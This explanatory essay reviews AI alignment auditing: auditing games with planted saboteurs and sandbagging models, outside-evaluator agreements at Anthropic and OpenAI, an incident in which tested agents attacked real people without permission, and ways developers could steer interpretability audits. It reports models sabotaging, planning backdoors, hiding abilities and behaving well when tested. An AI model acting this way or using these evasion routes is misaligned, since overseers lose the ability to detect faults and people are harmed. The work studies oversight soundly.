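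Petri's overall report identified only the blatant saboteur. Petri's summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage by the other two also, but this evidence was lost when Petri combined thousands of transcripts, many of which showed other erratic behaviour. Bowman recovered it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning or bizarre behaviour.

Bowman also missed some evidence during the game. When somebody asked one of the subtle saboteurs to continue the words "The next time I'm deployed," it wrote that it planned to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors.

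The two labels didn't cover other faults. One of the benign models, acting as a monitor, had given a clearly false report. This was one reason Bowman didn't rule out sabotage, but he found no other clear examples. In the game it was enough to call the model benign, whereas in a real audit someone would have to explain the report. The game also counts a probability of sabotage just under 50% as a correct answer for a benign model, though that would hardly justify releasing it.

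Auditors who start with the right hypothesis can still fail to confirm it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a red team altered five models, some of which hid their abilities under certain conditions. The blue team knew what kind of fault to look for but couldn't reliably tell the models that hid their abilities from the benign ones. Tests of the models' answers failed because the altered models imitated weaker models convincingly. Treutlein and colleagues likewise expect saboteurs to be much harder to catch if their damage looks like honest mistakes, or if they behave well whenever they recognise a test.

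### Verbal and algorithmic hypotheses

Hypotheses in these games differ in form from those in interchange studies. The Left Boundary hypothesis about Alpaca specifies an intermediate variable and its value for every input, and predicts the answer after every swap. AuditBench's agent writes a short file about each suspected behaviour, with the trigger, the change in the model's responses, quotations as evidence, and similar prompts that had no effect. The file describes how the model's outputs depend on its inputs, but not how the model computes them.

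The agent's method resembles a swap in that the agent is instructed to change one detail of a prompt at a time, such as the company a user works for, and compare the responses. But the agent changes only the prompt, so unlike the swaps in Alpaca, its comparisons can't distinguish between algorithms that always give the same answers.

Auditors in these games used interpretability tools to find leads, then followed them up by reading training data or questioning the model. In the published accounts, no team or agent wrote down an algorithm with intermediate variables and tested it with interchange interventions. The closest thing to such a test is Anthropic's experiment with the features for reward model errors, which showed that an internal variable affects the recipe, but not how the model computes that variable or combines it with others.

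The counts of explanations for the XOR networks therefore don't apply directly to these audits. Those counts covered algorithms and their locations, but the claim that a model flatters its users is true whichever algorithm produces the flattery.

Claims about motive are more exposed, because they imply something about the steps in between. The answer to Anthropic's game is itself a claim of this kind, since it attributes the behaviours to a pursuit of high scores. Two other explanations would also account for a model that exploits the 47 errors it practised:

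| Explanation | Exploits the 47 practised errors? | Exploits the other five? | Exploits a new error if told that chatbots never do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It pursues high scores from reward models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It learned 47 separate habits | Yes | No | No |
| It imitates the chatbots in its training documents | Yes | Yes | No |

The model's behaviour on the five errors it hadn't practised rules out the explanation that it had only learned separate habits. This test is informative because a model can fail it. In the open-source replication, a version trained on pairs of better and worse responses exploited unpractised errors, but a version trained only on high-scoring responses didn't.

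Imitation is harder to exclude. AuditBench reprints a summary of a fictional study, similar to the one in Anthropic's game, in which chatbots put chocolate in unsuitable recipes. A model that copied those chatbots could exploit all 52 errors without aiming for a higher score. Anthropic also tested the model on errors introduced only during the evaluation, but the descriptions of those errors also say that chatbots exploit them, so the test doesn't separate the two explanations.

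A model that pursues high scores might exploit any new weakness it learns about, while one that imitates other chatbots would first need to read about them doing so. An auditor could turn both explanations into algorithmic hypotheses, with one variable for what reward models score highly and another for what chatbots do, and look for each variable in the model's internal state. The choice of mapping, test inputs and rival hypotheses would then matter as much as it did for Alpaca.

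Someone must also judge whether a verbal hypothesis matches the truth. AuditBench's grader accepts a guess only if it strongly implies the planted behaviour, so "sycophancy" is not a correct guess when the planted behaviour is "becomes peppier over time". A looser grader would have produced a higher success rate from the same transcripts.

### What the games leave out

In a real audit, nobody has the answer or can score the result, and auditors don't know whether there is anything to find. AuditBench's agent was told that every model had a planted behaviour and was not penalized for wrong guesses, so a run could count as successful with one correct guess and nine false ones. AuditBench's success rates therefore can't be used to estimate how often the agent would wrongly flag a harmless model. The sabotage game included harmless models, but only two.

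The organiser's answer can also be incomplete. When Sheshadri and colleagues checked 11,060 transcripts for behaviours they hadn't planted, they found that some models continued past the end of their own turn and invented the user's reply. This happened in 20.3% of the transcripts, nearly all of them from KTO models. The cause was a bug in the training data. In an average of 11.2% of the KTO training pairs, the response the model was meant to learn was a user's message. The researchers fixed the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. An agent that had reported this fault would have earned no credit under the game's rules.

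Organisers choose faults that they can describe and train into a model. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that faults added through such narrow training may leave clearer traces than faults that develop gradually during ordinary training. Organisers also decide what access auditors get, whereas in real evaluations that access depends on agreements with the developer.

Google DeepMind's *Gram* (2026) is an audit without a planted objective. The researchers placed Gemini models in 17 simulated jobs that gave them an incentive to commit sabotage, and the models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs. They attribute many of these cases to "overeagerness", meaning excessive role-playing and pursuit of the assigned goal. In a game, the red team could say whether this diagnosis was right. For Gemini, an auditor would have to find a situation where an overeager model and a deliberate saboteur would act differently,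 such as a job where sabotage would not help finish the task.

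## Who sets the questions when developers and outside evaluators assess a model

In an auditing game, the organisers choose the fault, the question and the auditors' access. When outsiders assess a developer's real model, they must agree with the developer on what they may examine and publish. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced agreements of this kind in autumn 2026. Most of the work under these agreements concerns how models behave and how the companies manage them, and only one evaluator has a published task centred on a model's internal state.

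### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The pledge gives the evaluators three jobs: verifying that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, reporting incidents, and helping to assess the alignment of both finished models and the processes that train them. Anthropic largely sets the question for the first job, because the evaluators compare its conduct with its own promises. The third job leaves far more undecided, including what would count as misalignment and where to look for it.

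Anthropic named the first team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October. The team comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI models. Six METR employees received Anthropic equipment and office space. Anthropic can't veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to remove certain sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators, including the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

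Anthropic argues that it can't show the public all the information relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Its solution is to let evaluators see that information and publish their reasoned conclusions. It also says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially.

Gyges thinks METR fails a stricter test of independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Anthropic's power to do this matters more for the choice of question than the social ties do, because evaluators who could lose their access have a reason to avoid unwelcome topics. But METR had already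 publicly criticised Anthropic's arguments quite severely.

### Reviewing an argument the developer wrote

Much of METR's earlier work for Anthropic consisted of reviewing risk reports, in which the company argues that its models pose little danger of a particular kind. The developer first states the claim and selects the evidence, and the reviewer then judges whether the evidence supports the claim. In March, for example, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage.

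A reviewer can still challenge a developer's evidence, as METR (2026) did in a May review. Anthropic had claimed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. It based this partly on an internal survey of how people used the model. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

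METR also thought Anthropic had left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of it, which could also contribute to the danger. If a survey's only question is whether a model could replace a researcher, people would answer "no" both if the model barely helped them and if it doubled their speed. These situations differ in risk, but the answers wouldn't distinguish them, just as no set of correct answers could distinguish the four hypotheses about Alpaca.

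METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence didn't adequately support the claim, and that it would probably have disagreed with the claim on that evidence alone. It accepted the claim because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It also expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines of an updated review. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on confidential material from its previous review, including five passages missing from a public report and answers to more than two dozen questions. Reviewers didn't need confidential information to notice that the argument skipped partial automation, but they did need it to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

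The terms of these reviews varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report of August 2026. METR had engaged them before the new access began, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. This is good evidence that the published review was their own, but weaker evidence of how Anthropic would have treated a more damaging one. Reviewers who have only the developer's report also can't check its claims against the model.

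### A threshold and the evidence behind it

By November, METR had much more information. Anthropic had shared a private version of the August report and extensive internal data so that METR could assess how far AI was accelerating the company's research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, so a reader who asked only about that risk would have found no disagreement. But the evaluators also thought that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

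The choice of a round number also affected what the public learned. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private versions of one claim. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, its central estimate was just below 2. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

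The public sentence was consistent with 1.97, but it would have fit 1.3 equally well. A cutoff turns a measurement into a yes or no, and whoever sets it decides which differences the result leaves out. Researchers who choose a passing score for interchange intervention accuracy have the same power, although they usually publish the actual score too.

Readers can't check most of the evidence for METR's own conclusions. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the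 important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure about it. This is a looser form of non-uniqueness than in the XOR networks. Anyone could download those networks' weights and look for another explanation, but only METR and Anthropic have seen the redacted evidence, so only they can suggest a rival interpretation of it.

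Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of an earlier incident at OpenAI, had argued against relying on evaluators' judgement in this way. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she says evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can form their own views and tell which evaluators are competent. She accepts that trade secrets and limited staff time will prevent full disclosure. METR's table of redactions helps readers see where material is missing, but they still can't tell how a different analyst would have interpreted it.

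### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised access like Anthropic's. The programme that followed is narrower, as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes their tasks at length, and Transluce, one of the four, has published its own terms. The table uses "checkpoint" for a copy of a model saved partway through training.

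| Assessor | Agreed subject | Material | Room to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, evaluation results, monitoring systems | Tests four agreed claims |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Sets its own priorities within the run |
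| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment evaluations capture behaviours such as deception | A handful of models, selected evaluations, many transcripts | Can request more access, but OpenAI decides |
| Goodfire | Monitoring, debugging and aligning training runs | Model internals | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI had described its earlier arrangements with outside laboratories as open-ended testing, in which the laboratories used their own methods to reach a claim about the model. They often saw only a version from shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this was too late, because a model can cause harm inside the company long before its release. It adds that some risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo asked for the same access as an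 employee. It was able to place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, with defined limits on what they can see.

OpenAI and Apollo Research word Apollo's task differently. OpenAI lists four claims for Apollo to assess, beginning with "Training did not incentivize subversion." Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) presents the same four subjects as open questions: whether training incentivizes subversion, whether evaluations can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

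The same experiments could bear on either a claim or a question. If they find nothing, a reader may take the claim as confirmed, whereas the question stays open. Apollo can reduce this risk because it has the right to publish its limitations and the questions it couldn't assess.

The definition of subversion matters as much as the wording. Apollo is investigating whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or control mechanisms. A model that flattered its users but left those mechanisms alone could pass on all four subjects, so a favourable report wouldn't show that OpenAI's models are aligned in general.

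OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. An employee's remark can still suggest a hypothesis, even if Apollo then has to find its own evidence.

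METR has the most freedom to form hypotheses. Within the one training run, it can choose what to search for and design new experiments based on the results. OpenAI has also asked it to look for failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. But a fault that arose in another run, or at another stage of training, could fall outside the assessment.

Starting in early December, staff at the nonprofit Transluce will have six weeks to judge whether OpenAI's internal evaluations of its own models capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). They may also run some of their own tests. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that this access isn't comparable to an employee's.

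Under the agreement, OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. It receives no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

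Transluce controls what its report says, with two exceptions. OpenAI may request the removal of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that exist only inside the company. It will study at least one such model. If that model deceived its evaluators and the released models didn't, the public report would cover only the released ones. The committee would receive the full version, so somebody outside the management would know, but no outside researcher could propose another explanation.

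### Who examines the model's internals

Goodfire, an interpretability company, is the assessor whose agreed task centres on the model's internals, which its researchers will analyse with the company's own software. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, the findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make the models safer. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz welcomes the help but thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

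Contract work of this kind could well improve a model. But an auditor who wants to say that a fault is absent can't stop, as an engineer can, at the first explanation that leads to a working repair.

Access to a model's written reasoning doesn't replace access to its internals. Transluce will be able to read the raw chain of thought, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. That text may reveal a plan or suggest hypotheses that an evaluator wouldn't otherwise have considered. But because the text is an output, an evaluator would have to intervene on the model's internal state to test whether it also keeps a variable for "somebody is watching".

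Developers run experiments of roughly this kind on their own models. In the work on evaluation awareness that Nanda cited, Anthropic's researchers named the concept and ran the test, by adding a vector to the model's internal state. If such a vector makes a model behave worse, there are several possible explanations. The most obvious is that the model had been behaving well because it recognised a test. The vector might also have changed whether the model thought the people in the scenario were real, or made it less cautious. These explanations lead to different predictions. For example, if the vector works only through recognition of tests, it should have little effect on ordinary requests that nobody would mistake for a test.

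To use such an experiment properly, an outside evaluator would need, besides the final score, the examples the developer used to find the vector, the other concepts it tried, and the results for random vectors of the same size. METR's access at Anthropic might be broad enough to obtain these. It's unclear whether METR will use its access this way, since its published reviews so far have addressed the company's arguments about risk.

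### Two explanations of one incident

An incident in July 2026 shows how evaluator and developer can each have a stake in how a model's behaviour is explained. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing what models could do in cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute had given the models access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data transfers. Some agents running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had acted against real people and organisations without permission.

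AISI's first explanations included faults in its own test. According to Cyber Daily, AISI had set up the tasks incorrectly, leaving them with no apparent solution, and thought this had pushed the models towards more transgressive approaches. It also hadn't told the models to avoid deceiving people, and said it hadn't previously been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

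In October, AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* re-examined why Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned attack and drew wider lessons for oversight. The title partly attributes the attack to the model's alignment, whereas the first explanations concerned the test.

The two kinds of explanation can both be true, since a badly designed task can create pressure to misbehave and a poorly aligned model can misbehave under that pressure. But if the missing instruction was decisive, evaluators should write better instructions, whereas if the model would have acted the same way with better instructions, the developer has to change its training.

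AISI would have an interest in blaming the model, and Anthropic in blaming the test. AISI publicly acknowledged mistakes in its own test, which makes its account more credible but doesn't show that it considered every explanation.

The model might, for example, have assumed its targets were part of an exercise. An evaluator could test this by repeating the scenario and telling the model that the target is a real, unrelated person. A fall in the rate of attacks would support this explanation. If the rate stayed the same, the model might have believed the person was real but prioritized the task, or it might have read the statement and still treated everything as a simulation. To tell which, researchers would need a hypothesis with a variable for whether the target is real, and would have to intervene on that variable while leaving the prompt unchanged.

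In September, AISI also published a simulation study of another developer's model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which took similar unsanctioned actions more often than earlier OpenAI models did. An evaluator that works with several developers can take a hypothesis from its work with one and test it on another's models, which a company that studies only its own models is less able to do.

### What the White House accord adds

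Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a September 2026 set of voluntary commitments to the US government. As Anthropic summarises it, companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A pledge in those terms does not specify who decides what the outsiders examine. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its four assessments as a way of meeting its commitments under the accord, so the agreed scopes are one company's interpretation of what the pledge requires.

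A company could keep such a pledge by hiring an auditor only to check that it follows its own procedures. That auditor could confirm that the company examines its models' internals before release and never ask which hypotheses its researchers tested.

Cotra thinks this kind of verification has value but comes too early. She considers companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI still too vague to confirm or refute, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. An auditor who checks only those claims will miss whatever the company didn't think to claim. She wants outside investigators to form their own hypotheses about risk and find inventive ways to test them, as scientists do. METR's assessment at OpenAI comes closest of the four, although METR can pursue its hypotheses only within a single training run.

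## Whether an audited developer could steer the finding

A developer that helps to choose the hypotheses for an audit could affect the finding without falsifying any result. The argument runs as follows:

1. Several hypotheses can pass the same test, and they may give different answers to the auditor's question.
2. The developer knows more about the model than the auditor does. It has the training data and the results of its own experiments, and it may also propose the hypotheses.
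3. It can therefore put forward a hypothesis that passes and leave out a less welcome one that would also pass.
4. The auditor runs the test correctly and truthfully reports a pass.
5. Readers conclude that the model works as the hypothesis describes.

Every statement in the report is true, and the mistake comes only at the last step.

The developer can steer the finding only if the hypotheses that pass imply different answers to the auditor's question. The two XOR formulas, for example, implied different answers about whether a network records which input was true. But if every passing hypothesis implies that the model ignores who is watching, and that is what the auditor wants to know, the developer gains nothing by choosing among them.

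### Choosing among analyses

The GPT-2 study in *Explanation Multiplicity* gives a sense of how much choice an analyst can have. Of the 7,561 analysis specifications that produced a statement, 2,153 (28.5%) led to the statement that late layers dominate a sparse circuit. Suppose an analyst would like to report this statement. If the analyst draws five specifications at random, the chance that at least one of them leads to it is

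$$1-(1-0.285)^5\approx 0.81.$$

An analyst who runs one specification and reports the result has a 28.5% chance. In both cases readers see one report with reasonable settings, so they can't tell how many attempts came before it.

The 81% figure applies only if every draw produces a statement, but more than half of the study's specifications produced no circuit. If the draws include those specifications, only 13.6% lead to the favoured statement, and the chance of finding it in five draws is about 52%.

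A developer could get the finding they wanted without relying on luck, by running all the specifications in private and then picking one of the 2,153. Even the rarest finding, that early layers dominate a circuit of moderate size, results from 36 specifications. An auditor who checked any of these specifications would find only options that other researchers had already published.

This kind of search is easier when experiments are cheap. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) warns that when another run costs almost nothing, researchers may, intentionally or not, keep trying specifications until one works, and that the finished paper won't show that they did.

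### Missing a rare trigger

The choice of test inputs gives a developer a second opportunity. Suppose a model behaves badly on one ordinary input in 10,000, perhaps because the user mentions a particular employer. If an auditor draws 2,000 inputs at random, the chance that none of them contains the trigger is

$$(1-0.0001)^{2000}\approx 0.82.$$

A benign hypothesis that omits the trigger can then score 100%, because it predicts the same outputs as the true hypothesis on every test input. But a model that handles a million requests a day would receive the trigger about 100 times daily.

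The auditor would need about 30,000 random inputs for a 95% chance of including at least one with the trigger. Finding one might not be enough to reject the benign hypothesis, because a single wrong prediction among 2,000 still leaves it with a score of 99.95%, and the Alpaca researchers were reasonably satisfied with 90%.

Lan and colleagues suggest that auditors guard against cherry-picked examples by testing on random samples or on all the data. Random sampling would stop a developer from supplying only favorable inputs. But it does little to catch a trigger this rare, which even an honest auditor would probably miss. A developer that knew about the trigger and supplied the test set could raise the auditor's chance of missing it from 82% to 100%.

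### Habit and intent

A one-sided choice of hypotheses doesn't show that anyone meant to mislead. Researchers usually test the ideas that occur to them and use their software's default settings. In Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, researchers who use interchange interventions say that having to work out which hypotheses to test is a clear limitation of their own methods.

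Published papers also tend to leave out what a reader would need to judge the choice. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined ten papers for identification assumptions, the conditions under which the evidence would single out the claimed cause. None had a section that stated them. Five treated a good test score as support for a causal claim without saying what else had to be true, and three more, including the Alpaca study, did so in part. The other two, both critiques of existing methods, distinguished the score from the claim.

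Lin and Liu picked the ten papers by hand, so these counts don't show how common the habit is. Two other people coded 30 papers from their titles and abstracts and again found no section of this kind. They often disagreed about whether a vague remark on limitations should count as partial disclosure. None of these papers had to satisfy a regulator, so habit and convention explain the omissions better than a wish to deceive.

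An auditor who sees only the final report can't easily tell whether the developer chose a hypothesis out of habit or to steer the finding. A long run of favourable findings wouldn't settle the question, because a team that always uses the same default settings may keep getting the same kind of result. Better evidence of intent would be a record showing that the developer tested an unwelcome hypothesis, saw it pass, and left it out of the report.

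Asking for disclosure helps with honest analysts, who may not have noticed that they made a choice, but it helps less with a developer that is willing to hide something. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its proposal for four levels of assurance. Audits at the two lower levels can find mistakes but are less likely to find fraud, and only the two higher levels are meant to deal with deliberate deception.

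The same proposal describes how an audit can mislead readers even if every finding is correct. A company has many models at once, including internal versions and versions for particular customers. An auditor may examine the most visible or best-behaved one and find it safe, and readers may take that finding as a judgment of the whole company. According to the proposal, auditors often end up examining whatever is easiest without meaning to. A developer could cause the same problem on purpose by offering the model it is least worried about.

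Auditors also have a stake in the finding. An auditor who depends on the developer for access or payment may prefer a reassuring hypothesis, while one who wants attention or more funding may prefer an alarming one. Either could search for the hypothesis they prefer in the same way a developer could.

### Explanations between opposed parties

Researchers have studied this problem most directly for automated decisions about people. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this setting with debugging. Engineers debugging their own model all want the most informative explanation, but a bank that has to explain why it refused a loan wants an explanation that the applicant can't use to challenge the decision.

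One common way to explain a decision is to name a change that would have reversed it, as in "you would have received the loan if your income had been €10,000 higher". Bordt and colleagues looked for such explanations in a standard set of German credit records with 20 facts about each person. With an ordinary model, they found more than 100 different explanations for every person, all of them true. A bank that feared a discrimination complaint could offer one about income and avoid any that mentioned the applicant's postcode.

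The bank can also pick the explanation method, the method's settings, and the people the method compares the applicant with. It can even pick the model. On one set of medical records, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but the explanations of their predictions could differ considerably even for a patient on whom they agreed.

An examiner with full access can read the bank's code and check that nobody tampered with the explanation method. But the examiner usually can't show that the bank chose the wrong explanation, because there is no correct one to compare it with. Bordt and colleagues conclude that the examiner should ignore the bank's explanations and test its decisions directly, using tests and data the examiner chooses.

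Their conclusion carries over to alignment audits with two changes. First, they studied explanations of single decisions, which often make no further prediction. A high-level hypothesis predicts the results of many different swaps, so it can be proved wrong, which leaves a developer fewer options than the bank has. Second, an examiner can measure suspected discrimination in the decisions themselves, but an auditor looking for a hidden objective may not be able to rely on behaviour, because a model might behave well whenever it recognises a test. The auditor may therefore still need explanations of the model's internals, but should follow Bordt and colleagues' advice to design the tests independently.

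Test scores can mislead too. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) studies explanations that highlight the words behind a language model's decision. One standard score for these explanations, comprehensiveness, measures how far the model's confidence falls when the highlighted words are deleted. If a model assigns a 70% probability to a film review being positive, and 40% after the deletion, the score is 0.3. One of the four metrics in the GPT-2 study is a version of comprehensiveness for circuits.

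Hsia and colleagues raised this score without improving any explanation. They changed how the model responded to reviews with words missing, which it receives only during scoring. On complete reviews, its predictions and the highlighted words stayed the same. For one explanation method, the score on film reviews rose from 0.18 to 0.89. Highlighting words at random scored 0.01 with the original model and 0.65 with the altered one. The best genuine method scored 0.38 with the original model.

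This goes beyond choosing a hypothesis, because somebody had to modify the model. But a developer can modify its own model, and interchange interventions also measure behaviour in artificial conditions that may never occur in ordinary use. The result gives auditors a reason to confirm that they are testing the model that the public uses, which *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends from its second level upwards.

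Other researchers have built models whose explanations deliberately hide what the models rely on, to demonstrate that this is possible. Research papers don't appear to document any case of a developer steering an interpretability audit, though news reports or regulators' files might contain one. This is only slightly reassuring, because few such audits have taken place and a report wouldn't show a hypothesis that nobody mentioned.

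### What limits a developer

A developer can't choose just any hypothesis it likes, because many fail the tests. Two of the four hypotheses about Alpaca scored poorly, and a formula that gave the right answer to every input failed when tested against an XOR network with two hidden neurons. The developer needs a favourable hypothesis that passes, and there may not be one.

An auditor with full access can also test other hypotheses. At the third level of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*, auditors could inspect the internals of all the company's models and look into any area of concern. A developer that left out an unwelcome hypothesis would then risk the auditor finding it, along with evidence that the developer already knew. That risk is a real deterrent, but it depends on the auditor having enough time and thinking of the hypothesis. The scope and redaction terms that evaluators agreed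 with Anthropic and OpenAI also affect how much of such a discovery would reach the public.

A dishonest explanation can't raise the score from a sound verifier, like the one for the permutation networks. Most interpretability tests lack this protection, including one that researchers designed to be strict.

### Causal scrubbing

That test comes from *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research. The idea is that a hypothesis about what matters inside a network also implies what doesn't. If the hypothesis is right, a researcher should be able to scramble everything it treats as irrelevant without harming the network's performance.

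Suppose a network receives three numbers and has to say whether either of the first two is above 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the two results, and part C is irrelevant. The test on the input (5, 6, 7) works like this:

1. Replace A's output with its output on another input whose first number is also above 3, such as (8, 0, 4).
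2. Replace B's output with its output on an input whose second number is also above 3.
3. Replace C's output with its output on any input at all.
4. Let D combine these replacements, and compare the answer with the right one.

In a larger network, the researcher works backwards from the output and makes every replacement the hypothesis allows, all at once. The researcher repeats this for many inputs and reports how much of the network's performance remained. 100% means the network did as well as usual, and 0% means it did no better than if someone had shuffled the right answers.

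The method can give popular explanations low scores. Language models often continue a repeated phrase by finding where it appeared before, so that after an earlier "Harry Potter", a second "Harry" leads to "Potter". Researchers had a simple account of how small models do this. When the Redwood team tested a version of that account on a two-layer model, it recovered only 35% of the performance. The figure rose to 86% after the team added more detail to the account, for instance that the model can match three words or word fragments in a row instead of one.

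But a hypothesis can also score well by claiming very little. The team tested three claims about a network that checks whether brackets are balanced. The first and second claims together recovered 88% of the performance, the first and third recovered 84%, and all three recovered 72%. The score fell because a more specific hypothesis allows more replacements and so has more chances to fail. A hypothesis that everything matters allows no replacements, so it recovers 100% but explains nothing. A developer that wanted a high score could therefore keep its hypothesis vague.

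The researchers acknowledge that their method may not reject a hypothesis that is false or incomplete in an important way. Their example is a network that uses a rule of thumb and has other parts that suppress the rule when it doesn't apply. On inputs where the rule works, those parts only interfere. A hypothesis that leaves them out can make the rule seem to account for more of the performance than it does, so the researcher may stop looking.

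Averaging can also hide an error. Take a network that should add $x$ and $y$, where $y$ is equally likely to be 1 or −1, but whose answer is always 2 too high. Somebody proposes that it ignores $y$. This is false, but the hypothesis allows the researcher to replace $y$ at random:

| Real $y$ | Replacement | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 |

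The average error is 2, the same as before the replacements, so the false hypothesis passes. Anyone who checked the errors one by one would see that the replacements had changed half of them.

The method is also limited to the inputs that somebody supplies, and it can't separate two features that always occur together in them. If every test prompt that mentions a supervisor also looks like an exam, a part of the model that detects exams will pass the test for detecting supervisors.

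Redwood Research thinks an opponent could solve some of these problems by adding detail to the hypothesis wherever this changes the result most. If somebody had left out the parts that counteract the rule of thumb, the opponent could add them and show that the score had been too high. This wouldn't help in the example with $x$ and $y$, where the average error stays at 2 even after the opponent adds $y$.

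Strict tests may also be unpopular with the people who would have to run them. Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, later commented that few others had built on the method, partly because it makes their explanations look bad. He thought the explanations really were unimpressive. A developer choosing its own test would have the same reason to avoid this one.

### Registering the hypothesis in advance

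Each of the main safeguards removes a particular choice. With preregistration, researchers publish their predictions and planned analysis before running an experiment, so they can't pick a hypothesis after seeing the results. *Reproducibility* (2025) explains that preregistration lets reviewers tell predictions from after-the-fact explanations. Researchers in other fields report that it adds stress and lengthens projects, but they generally recommend it. Publishers of AI research don't require it.

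*Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive a model's pretraining, shows how advance registration can work. It registered its measures, thresholds and predictions, along with results that would count against its claims. Seven of those results applied in the end, and two occurred. The registration allowed later changes only as dated additions, and the published record lists the failed predictions next to the successful ones. *Explanation Multiplicity* kept a similar log of changes, noting whether the author made each one before or after seeing the result it affected.

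By the time of an audit, the developer has had the model for months. It could run every analysis privately, find the one it likes, and then register that analysis as its plan. Registration would make the choice look more credible, even though the developer made it after seeing the results. As a partial remedy, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* proposes making researchers disclose their earlier trials, including how many versions they tried and whether the results influenced their hypotheses. The developer and the auditor could also agree on a list of defensible specifications, from which the auditor would draw one at random. In the GPT-2 example, this would bring the chance of getting the favoured statement back down to 28.5%.

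Registration also needs a date that outsiders can trust. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) had a plan that its authors froze on 26 October 2026, but only their private repository records the date. They published the plan's hash, a short code calculated from the file, which lets readers check that a copy is unaltered but doesn't prove when they wrote the plan. A developer could solve this by sending the hash to the auditor before the tests begin, and wouldn't have to reveal the plan until later.

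### Reporting every candidate

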